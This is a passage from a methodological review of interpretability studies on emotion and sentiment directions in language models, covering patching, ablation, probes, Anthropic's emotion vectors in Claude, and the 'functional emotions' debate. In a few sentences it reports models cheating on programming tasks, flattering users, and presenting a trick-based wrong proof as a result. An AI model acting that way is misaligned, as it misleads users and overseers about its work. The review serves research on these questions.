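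These patches locate a step in the computation but don't isolate an emotion. The two descriptions differ in people, events and wording, and each patch copies everything the chosen components carry. A patch would also succeed if those components carried only a signal to output the word "anger". Patching along a single direction, or between matched pairs that differ only in emotion, would narrow down what the patch transfers.

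Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, used more closely matched texts. One set contains "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", the same sentence with "rejected from", and a neutral sentence about an email. In three small models, he copied hidden states from the emotional versions into the neutral one and looked for the layer where this most affected the model's preference for words like "congratulations". The effect peaked at 53–66% of the models' depth for good news and at 14–27% for bad news. Venkatesh concludes that models process negative valence earlier than positive.

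The definition of the peak makes this conclusion doubtful. He defines the effect as the change in the preference score and the peak as its maximum. Bad news lowers the score, so unless he reversed the sign for bad news, the maximum is at the layer where the patch lowered the score least. The peak would then fall in early layers merely because the news had not yet influenced the answer there.

### Changing the judgement behind the emotion

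According to appraisal theory in psychology, emotions follow from judgements about an event, such as how pleasant it is and who is responsible. A bad outcome tends to produce anger if someone else caused it and guilt if you did. Tak and colleagues tested whether changing a model's internal representation of such a judgement changes the emotion the model names.

The writers of the crowd-enVENT descriptions had rated their events on 23 of these appraisals. For each appraisal, Tak and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict the rating from the hidden state, and took its weights as a vector v. Because the vectors for different appraisals overlap, the researchers removed the part of v that lies in the span of the others. They then scaled the remainder, z, to unit length and added β times the result to the hidden state.

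This experiment used only Llama 3.2 1B. At layer 9, a positive β for "someone else was responsible" made the model answer "anger" more often, and a negative β made it answer "guilt" more often. Raising pleasantness increased joy and pride, and lowering it increased sadness, guilt and anger. The same edits gave implausible results in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones.

These changes match the predictions of appraisal theory, so they are more informative than steering towards anger with an anger vector. A combined test is harder to interpret because the paper describes its result inconsistently. When the researchers raised pleasantness and other people's responsibility together, there was more pride and no further increase in joy according to the text, but more joy according to the figure caption. Joy fits the theory better, since pride goes with being responsible oneself.

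Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the causal order is uncertain. The model might derive the emotion from the appraisals or the appraisals from the emotion, or the two might only be correlated. They can't distinguish these possibilities with this edit. They removed the overlap between one appraisal and the others, but not between appraisals and emotions, and they found that the pleasantness vector resembles the vectors for pleasant emotions up to the middle layers. Adding pleasantness may therefore be partly the same as adding joy. A useful follow-up would be to remove the emotion directions from z as well and check whether the answers still change.

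### A patch that works through an unused coordinate

Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can change an answer through parts of the hidden state that don't normally determine it. In the three-number model, a and b equal the sentiment, c is always 0, and the output is the sign of b + 2c. Take the positive text (1, 1, 0) and patch it along v = (1, 0, 1)/√2 with the value from the negative text (−1, −1, 0):

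projection of the positive text = 1/√2

projection of the negative text = −1/√2

new state = (1, 1, 0) + (−1/√2 − 1/√2) × (1, 0, 1)/√2 = (0, 1, −1)

Now b + 2c = 1 − 2 = −1, so the answer flips to "negative", even though b, the only coordinate that determines the answer in natural text, is still 1. Patching along a alone does not change the answer because a has no effect on the output, and patching along c alone does not change it because c never differs between texts. Patching along v does change it because v mixes a and c, so the difference in a between the texts produces a change in c, which affects the output.

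A deletion test doesn't reveal the problem. Deleting v from the positive text gives (0.5, 1, −0.5), so b + 2c = 0 and the model has no answer. A researcher who patched and deleted this direction would get two positive results and still be wrong about how the model works. This matters for the fall from 100% to 62% in Pythia-2.8b, because Tigges and colleagues deleted directions they had found by patching.

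DAS also tends to favour such mixtures because it is optimised for the largest effect. In the three-number model, the direction that moves b + 2c furthest is about (0.44, 0.71, 0.55), which uses all three coordinates. Patching along it takes b + 2c from 1 to −3.2, although a real negative text gives only −1. On the toy reviews, the DAS direction of Tigges and colleagues shifted the model's preference by 109.8%, slightly more than a complete reversal. The same tendency may explain the excess, but an excess this small could have other causes.

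Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small. The prompt mentions that Mary and John went shopping and then breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model has to complete with "Mary". Earlier research had traced how the model keeps track of the order of the names, and found that the feed-forward step in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to look for a direction there:

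| Patch | Reduction in the preference for the right name (%) |
|---|---|
| DAS direction in the feed-forward step | 46.7 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 |
| Whole feed-forward step | −8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 |

The "disconnected part" of a direction is the part that has no effect on what comes next. Inside the feed-forward step, 3,072 numbers feed into an output of only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. Most of the feed-forward patch's success depended on them. Patching one direction also did more than patching the whole step, which is suspicious. When the researchers replaced the step's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

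In the residual stream, all three patches give similar results. Makelov and colleagues argue that patches there are less prone to the problem because everything the model has computed at a token passes through the residual stream, so no direction in it is disconnected from all later layers. To check for disconnected parts, they had to estimate which directions matter from the attention heads that do this particular task. Tigges and colleagues also patched the residual stream, so their flips are more trustworthy than flips from a feed-forward patch would be, though the problem could still affect them. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may overfit and may produce unnatural hidden states.

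### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called such patches an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. People from both sides worked together on the sentiment study, including Geiger and Neel Nanda, a co-author of Makelov's paper.

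The reply argues that hidden states normally vary in directions that the next step ignores, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part. For example, it applies the test to the coordinate that carries the answer in the toy network (b here). Removing the disconnected part of (0, 1, 0) leaves (0, 0.2, 0.4), and patching along that has only 20% of the original effect. The direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine therefore seems to fail the test.

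This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues scaled it back to unit length before patching. A footnote in the reply says that this rescaling would make the problem worse, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result. Patching along the unit vector (0, 1, 2)/√5 changes b + 2c from 1 to −1, which is the full effect.

The rescaled test doesn't catch the misleading direction (1, 0, 1)/√2 either, because removing its disconnected part and rescaling gives the same vector. A network with a single output is too simple to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's coordinates can make the misleading direction look like the genuine one and vice versa. They think their real examples are different, because such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

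Two of the reply's other criticisms have more force:

- The feed-forward patch lowered the preference for the right name by 46.7%, but it changed the answer only 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often share a job, and that three contributions of this size would change the answer.
- In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted to a single pair may have learned only to return one particular answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

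The sentiment study largely meets that recommendation, since the direction it derived from toy reviews also flipped answers on SST. The interpretation is still disputed. Both sides accept a successful patch as evidence that changing a direction changes the output. To show that the model relies on that direction with ordinary text, one must also show that natural texts differ along the part of the direction that later layers use. Makelov and colleagues did this in GPT-2 by computing the direction to which the relevant attention heads are most sensitive and finding that its cosine with their residual-stream direction was 0.78.

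### Deletions of equal size

Deleting a random direction is often not a fair comparison for deleting a sentiment or emotion direction. Khan and colleagues examined this in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Their eight emotion directions, taken from GoEmotions, span seven dimensions. The researchers deleted all seven at one layer while the model classified 600 tweets as positive or negative.

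Deleting emotion lowered accuracy by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger one. Deleting seven random dimensions lowered it by only 0.78 and 0.46 points. But deleting emotion also changed the hidden states much more. It removed 4.66% of their squared length in the smaller model and 8.10% in the larger one, compared with 0.77% and 0.35% for the random deletion.

Khan and colleagues therefore weakened the emotion deletion for each tweet until it changed the hidden states as much as a random deletion did, and repeated this with 50 random spaces. The extra loss from deleting emotion shrank to:

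| Extra accuracy loss (points) | Tweets | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B model | 2.39 | 0.66 |
| 3B model | 1.10 | 0.57 |

SST-2 is the two-label version of SST. Khan and colleagues also ran all four comparisons with a second version of the directions, after removing patterns common in neutral text. Because one of the eight comparisons could look significant by chance, they corrected for multiple comparisons. All four results on tweets remained significant after the correction, but none on SST-2 did. The evidence for the 3B model on tweets is still borderline, because a stricter set of confidence intervals includes zero.

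The matched test shows that, at least on tweets, a disturbance along the emotion directions does more harm than an equally large random one. A deletion's effect on squared length grows with the square of the fraction deleted, so the matched version removed only about two fifths of the emotion component in the smaller model and one fifth in the larger one. Most of the information was still readable, though weakened, so a small loss doesn't mean that the model could work without the emotion directions altogether.

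The results also do not show that the model uses emotion to judge sentiment. On tweets, the seven dimensions contain 57–59% of the squared length of a direction that Khan and colleagues derived from sentiment labels. Deleting emotion therefore deletes much of sentiment too, which could account for the whole effect. Khan and colleagues point this out and do not claim a specifically emotional mechanism. One could separate the two by first removing the sentiment direction from the emotion space and then deleting only what is left. Deleting other directions along which real texts vary just as much, such as topic or formality, would be a fairer control than deleting random dimensions.

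### Scoring the model or scoring a probe

The result of a deletion experiment also depends on which model is tested. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, averaged the hidden states of about 50 short texts for each of nine categories, eight emotions and neutral, and took the first principal component of the averages as a valence direction. He then deleted this direction at every layer and token while three models processed sentences from SST-2. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B. Deleting random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points on average.

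These results, which look like the strongest deletion results of all, measure the accuracy of a probe rather than of the model itself. Radwan trained a logistic regression probe on one layer's unaltered hidden states, then tested it on the same layer's hidden states after the deletion. Radwan did not have the models themselves classify whether a sentence was positive.

A frozen probe can fail after deletion even if the model would be unaffected. Suppose positive sentences have an average projection of 6 onto the valence direction, negative ones average 4, and the probe labels everything above 5 positive. Deletion sets every projection to 0, so the probe labels every sentence negative and is right about half the time. This would happen even if no later layer used the direction and other directions held a full copy of the sentiment. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy fell to 50.46%, close to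 the score from giving every sentence the same label.

Donnelly and Roegiest avoided this problem in the 2017 recurrent network by retraining the probe after each deletion, and Tigges and colleagues did so by scoring the model's own choice between "Positive" and "Negative". Radwan's results show that his probe depended on the valence direction, but they are much weaker evidence that the models did. He also deleted the direction at earlier layers, so some of the damage may have come from disrupting the models' own processing, but his score can't separate that from the probe's failure.

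The comparison with random directions doesn't solve this either. Radwan used only three random directions per model and matched their length, but not the amount that deleting them removes. He reports that the effect in Qwen3-8B is 196 standard deviations above the random results, but he estimated that standard deviation from three numbers.

Radwan's steering experiments are another reason for caution. Adding the valence direction changed the sentiment of generated text in Llama and Mistral models but had no detectable effect in Qwen and Gemma models. The largest deletion effect therefore occurred in a model family where adding the direction did not detectably change the sentiment of generated text. Radwan treats this as a difference between model families and limits his causal claim to the effect on the probe's readout. Repeating the deletion and comparing each model's own probabilities for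 "positive" and "negative", as Khan and colleagues did, would show whether the models' answers also change.

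## Whose emotion is being measured

All the experiments so far used labels such as "positive" or "anger", but the studies differ in whose emotion the label names. Suppose an anxious user pastes in a cheerful letter from a grieving widow, and a chatbot prepares a soothing reply. "The emotion" could then be any of five things:

- the tone of the text, which is cheerful
- the feeling of its author (or, in a story, of a character), which is grief
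- the feeling of the user, which is anxiety
- the tone of the coming reply, which is soothing
- a state of the model itself, which may match none of these and may not exist

In most datasets, several of the emotions a probe could be detecting coincide. An angry complaint usually has an angry tone and an angry author, and if the author types it into a chatbot, the author is also the user. A probe trained on such complaints can be very accurate without anyone knowing whether it detects the tone of the text, the author's emotion or the user's emotion.

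### What the earlier labels named

| What the label named | Studies before 2026 | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of a text | Radford and colleagues; Tigges and colleagues; Gagne and Dayan | Review ratings, templates or scores from other models |
| Feeling of an author or character | Tak and colleagues; Zou and colleagues | Writers' reports of their own emotions, or scenarios written to order |
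| Feeling of the user | Zhang and Zhong | A language model's labels for the user's message |
| Tone of the coming reply | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | An instruction such as "Always reply in anger" |

Whose emotion a probe measures depends on the token position as much as on the label. Tak and colleagues took their measurements at the end of a prompt that asked for the writer's emotion, where the hidden state also encodes the word the model is about to answer with. Steering studies often mixed the emotion expressed in existing text with the emotion expressed in the model's output. Konen and colleagues, for example, derived their directions from the tone of existing comments and used them to change the tone of new answers.

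None of these studies isolated a state of the model. To do that, a researcher would have to vary the state while keeping the text, the people and the reply the same, and label it without relying on any of them. The emotion that Zhang and Zhong could still detect late in a reply was the user's, and Wang and colleagues recorded their model's activity while it followed an instruction about tone.

### 171 vectors from stories

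In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic tried to separate these possibilities in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). They started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. They told it to convey the character's emotion without using the word or any direct synonym.

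They ran the stories through the model and averaged the hidden states in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Each emotion's vector is the average for stories about that emotion minus the average for stories about all emotions.

Every emotion appears with the same 100 topics, so differences between topics largely cancel. To remove other patterns unrelated to emotion, the researchers recorded hidden states on neutral conversations between a person and an AI assistant. They took enough principal components of these states to explain half the variance and deleted those directions from each vector.

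Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings also hold without this cleaning. Khan and colleagues found that it can matter in smaller models. In their Qwen2.5 experiments, a valence direction shifted sentiment answers more than any of 50 random directions did, but only after similar cleaning.

Cleaning can't remove a feature that differs between the emotional stories but hardly varies in the neutral conversations. For example, if frightened characters usually have racing hearts, the fear vector will partly represent racing hearts.

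These vectors come from labels for a fictional character's feeling, so the researchers had to test whether the vectors also respond to the user's feeling or to the tone of a reply.

### Changing only a number

One test varied only the number in the message "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the activity of the emotion vectors changed with the dose. In a more detailed version, a user reports feeling great and having no pain after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and asks for help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses. In the late layers, the "terrified" vector was more active at the higher, life-threatening dose, especially at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

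The two messages contain the same emotion words, so a detector of emotional vocabulary would give them the same score. The vector can't be measuring the feeling the user expresses either, because the user expresses happiness in both. The remaining difference could come from the danger of the situation or the tone of a worried reply. Some of it appears while the model is still processing the user's message, and Sofroniew and colleagues interpret that part as the model's assessment of the situation.

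### The present speaker and the other speaker

To separate the user's feeling from the tone of the reply, the researchers wrote eight messages for which a suitable reply would express a different emotion from the user's. In one, the user complains about having to write yet another boring report. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with their activity at the colon after "Assistant". Activity at the colon predicted activity during the first 20 tokens of the model's reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. Eight messages are too few for precise figures, but activity at the colon clearly predicts the reply's tone better.

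The next experiment looked for a representation reserved for the Assistant, the character the model plays in a chat. A model wrote dialogues in which the human and the Assistant had separately chosen emotions, such as an excited human and a melancholy Assistant. The researchers computed four sets of vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was:

| | On the human's turns | On the Assistant's turns |
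|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | present speaker | other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | other speaker | present speaker |

The two "present speaker" sets of vectors were very similar, as were the two "other speaker" sets, but present-speaker and other-speaker vectors were nearly at right angles. This is evidence against a special representation of the Assistant's emotions, which should have made the two sets in the bottom row resemble each other. The pattern was the same when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the human and the Assistant. The vectors from the stories were closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker vectors.

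The model represents the speaker's emotion separately from the other party's, and it uses the same directions whoever plays those roles. When the Assistant speaks, the story vectors mostly measure the emotion relevant to its words, but they would do the same for a character in a novel.

### Steering preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect what the model chooses. They listed 64 activities, from formatting data to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked the model which it would prefer in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They used the choices to compute an Elo score for each activity, a chess-style rating that rises when the activity is chosen over another. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data scored 1,374 and helping with the fraud scored 583.

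They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how active the vectors were on the words that named it. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector correlated with them at −0.74.

For the steering test, they added one vector at a time to the words naming half of the activities and left the other half unsteered as a control. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's win rate against an equally rated rival from 50% to about 77% and 15%, respectively. Across 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's activation and the activities' Elo scores predicted how much steering with that vector changed the scores (r = 0.85).

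This agreement is notable because in some earlier studies, the directions that detected a concept best were poor at steering. But valence alone could produce much of it. Pleasant vectors would be more active on preferred activities and raise the scores, and unpleasant ones would do the opposite. The researchers also chose the 35 vectors to include both positive and negative correlations, and a wide range tends to increase r.

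The steering vector was large, at half the average length of a hidden state, and was added across several middle layers. Because it was applied to the description of the activity, it may have changed how the model represented the activity. If the model now represents "format data" as something hostile, it may reject the activity even though its own attitude to formatting data hasn't changed.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) needed much weaker steering to change a Gemma model's choices, although it used a preference vector instead of an emotion vector. The experiment added the vector to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of another. As the strength went from −6% to +6% of the average length of a hidden state, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. Random directions of the same size had no effect, so a general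 disturbance is an unlikely explanation.

Steering Claude with emotion vectors also changed how often it misbehaved in tests, for example by cheating on programming tasks or flattering users.

### The search for a lasting state

Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current phrase or the next few tokens. A person who receives terrible news, by contrast, usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. In texts where two people feel different emotions, the vector for a person's emotion became active again when the text returned to that person, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

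Context carries over to later words. Two messages about an anniversary party were identical except that one said the couple's marriage had been "really hard" and the other "really good". In the late layers, the "happy" vector remained more active in the good version throughout the shared words that followed, and the difference was especially large at the colon after "Assistant".

The researchers also searched directly for a lasting state. They created dialogues in which a speaker has a given emotion but may hide it or talk about something else, and trained a logistic regression classifier to identify the emotion from the speaker's turns. With 15 emotions, chance accuracy was 6.7%. The classifier's accuracy was 76.0% when the speaker hid the emotion and 38.6% when the speaker discussed a neutral topic.

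These scores may not reflect a persistent emotion, because the scenarios began with a description of the speaker's emotional state, which attention could have retrieved. The classifier also did badly on ordinary documents, where scores were low overall and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned peculiarities of its training dialogues.

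They therefore found no lasting emotional state of the Assistant, but caution that their method could have missed one. The model might represent such a state non-linearly, or store it in the attention keys and values of earlier tokens. A seemingly steady mood over a conversation could then be the same emotion retrieved at each step. They leave open whether that difference from human emotion matters.

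### Replications in open models

Outside researchers can't examine Claude's hidden states, so they have repeated parts of the study on models with public weights. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the original procedure most closely. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of 205,200 stories and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* used fewer stories and two smaller models. The table shows how the first two principal components of the emotion vectors correlate with human ratings.

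| Model | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal | Steering tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | yes |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 | no |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 | no |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 | no |

The first two rows use a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, while the last two use the best layer for each correlation, so small differences between the two pairs mean little. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, despite the nearly identical figure, because arousal appeared as a separate axis only with all 171 emotions and only in the later layers.

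These results make it unlikely that the arrangement of emotions is specific to Claude or depends on training as an assistant. We can learn less from them about how the model processes emotion, because much of the arrangement is present before the first layer. The correlation in Gemma's token embeddings was already 0.48 for valence, though only 0.18 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues call the geometry unsurprising.

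Hollowell also checked where in ordinary text each vector is most active. Of the 171 vectors, 90 peaked on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often. The vectors for 36 emotions peaked on the digit in "NAME_1", a placeholder for a person's name in one collection of chats. The surrounding passages usually fit the emotion, but the most active token is a poor guide to whose emotion the vector has detected.

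One of the original tests failed in Gemma. Sofroniew and colleagues used 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog has died, and Claude's vectors generally identified the implied emotion. In Gemma, the right vector did not score highest for any of the 12. After Hollowell corrected for some vectors scoring higher on every message, the right one was among the top 15 each time. He does not count this as a replication because he chose the correction after seeing the failure. He had also measured at the end of the user's message, which was the weaker position in Claude too.

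*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) is the main source of evidence that emotion vectors change the output of small models. Steering moved the tone of the text in the intended direction in 37 of 40 cases, according to a separate emotion classifier. But the vectors for opposite emotions never pointed in opposite directions. The lowest cosine between "happy" and "sad" was 0.32, whereas opposites in Claude had negative cosines.

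The difference may come from which average each study subtracted. For vectors taken from generated stories, Jeong subtracted the average of neutral stories, while Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all emotions. Subtracting a neutral average leaves in whatever all emotional stories have in common. Suppose this shared part has length 1, and happiness adds 0.7 along a valence axis while sadness subtracts 0.7. The vectors are then (1, 0.7) and (1, −0.7), and their cosine is (1 − 0.49)/(1 + 0.49) = 0.34, even though their valences are opposite. Subtracting the average of the two vectors leaves (0, 0.7) and (0, −0.7), which have a cosine of −1.

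In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) subtracted the average over all categories and used the same procedure for every model. Across five model families, the distances between 21 emotion categories then had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. Changing details such as the number of stories, the layer or the token position could reduce the agreement between two sets of vectors from the same model to almost nothing. Two studies may therefore disagree about emotion vectors only because their methods differ.

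*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* gets closer to measuring a state of the model itself because its labels don't come from emotional text. It trained models to navigate a maze with emotionally neutral symbols, then extracted one vector for rewarded paths and one for punished paths. The punishment vector aligned with negative emotion concepts, and steering with it made the models describe themselves more negatively. The paper interprets the vectors as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. But a general representation of success and failure, which the model could apply to anyone's attempt at a task, might give similar results.

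### What "functional emotions" claims

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it expresses itself and behaves as a person might under the influence of an emotion, and that its internal representations of emotion concepts help cause this. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. On this view, the emotions can't be dismissed merely because they are role-play, since the model does all its work as an assistant by playing a role.

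Neither probes nor steering can settle whether the model feels anything. A probe for feelings would need labelled examples, and nobody has hidden states from models known to feel sad or known to feel nothing. Steering shows that adding a vector changes the model's output, including its statements about itself. If a model writes "I feel desperate" after someone adds the "desperate" vector, that sentence could still be true or false.

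If two systems carried out the same computation but only one of them felt something, all probing and steering experiments would give the same results in both. Some theories of consciousness hold that no such pair could exist, because the right computation is enough for feeling. Under such a theory, internal representations could be evidence of feeling, but the theory would have to specify which ones count. The slides for *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* conclude that many evaluative representations in AI are candidates for pleasant or unpleasant experience but some are not, and that theorists still need a fuller account of how such a representation must affect a system's output.

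Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, also disputes the claim about function, arguing that the vectors may track situations that people describe in emotional terms. A method that starts from 171 emotion words will find whatever correlates with those words and miss any part of the model's representation of the situation that doesn't. The Tylenol result fits this account and the original one equally well, since an overdose is both dangerous and terrifying.

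Peiris gives an example from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. As the model tried to prove something unprovable, the "desperate" vector became more active, then dropped when the model settled on a trivial trick. The "satisfied" vector rose as the model presented its result, although the proof was wrong. Peiris thinks the vectors were tracking a change of situation, from being stuck to having a way forward. That is plausible, but a person who wrongly believed the proof was finished would also feel satisfied, so the activity fits an emotional response too. The two accounts are hard to separate in principle, because appraisal theory holds that emotions follow from judgements about a situation. Peiris proposes running emotion vectors and sparse autoencoder features on the same episodes, including ones in which the model conceals what it is doing. If features for concealment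 are active while the emotion vectors stay flat, the emotion vectors do not capture something that matters for the model's behaviour.

Other critics want evidence of more of the functions that emotions serve in living things. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) lists two. Emotions determine what we see as relevant or threatening, and they reorganise our response by shifting attention, speeding up decisions and preparing us to act. The preference experiment is relevant to the second function, but it measured only which option the model chose. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts that the vectors influence behaviour and concludes that the strongest evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

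Nicole Rust makes the neuroscientific case for the term "emotion" in *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, an essay in The Transmitter. She compares it with "memory". People say that a laptop has memory because it stores and retrieves information, and nobody takes this to mean that it experiences remembering. She would prefer a different word for what Claude has but finds no good alternative.

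Rust goes further and infers, from the lack of evidence that Claude has feelings, that something like emotion can exist without them. If no available test could detect feelings in Claude, the lack of evidence doesn't show that they are absent. She also writes that the "desperate" pattern guided Claude towards working efficiently when it was running out of its token budget. In that example, Sofroniew and colleagues only observed that the vector was active and did not change it to see whether Claude would have worked differently.
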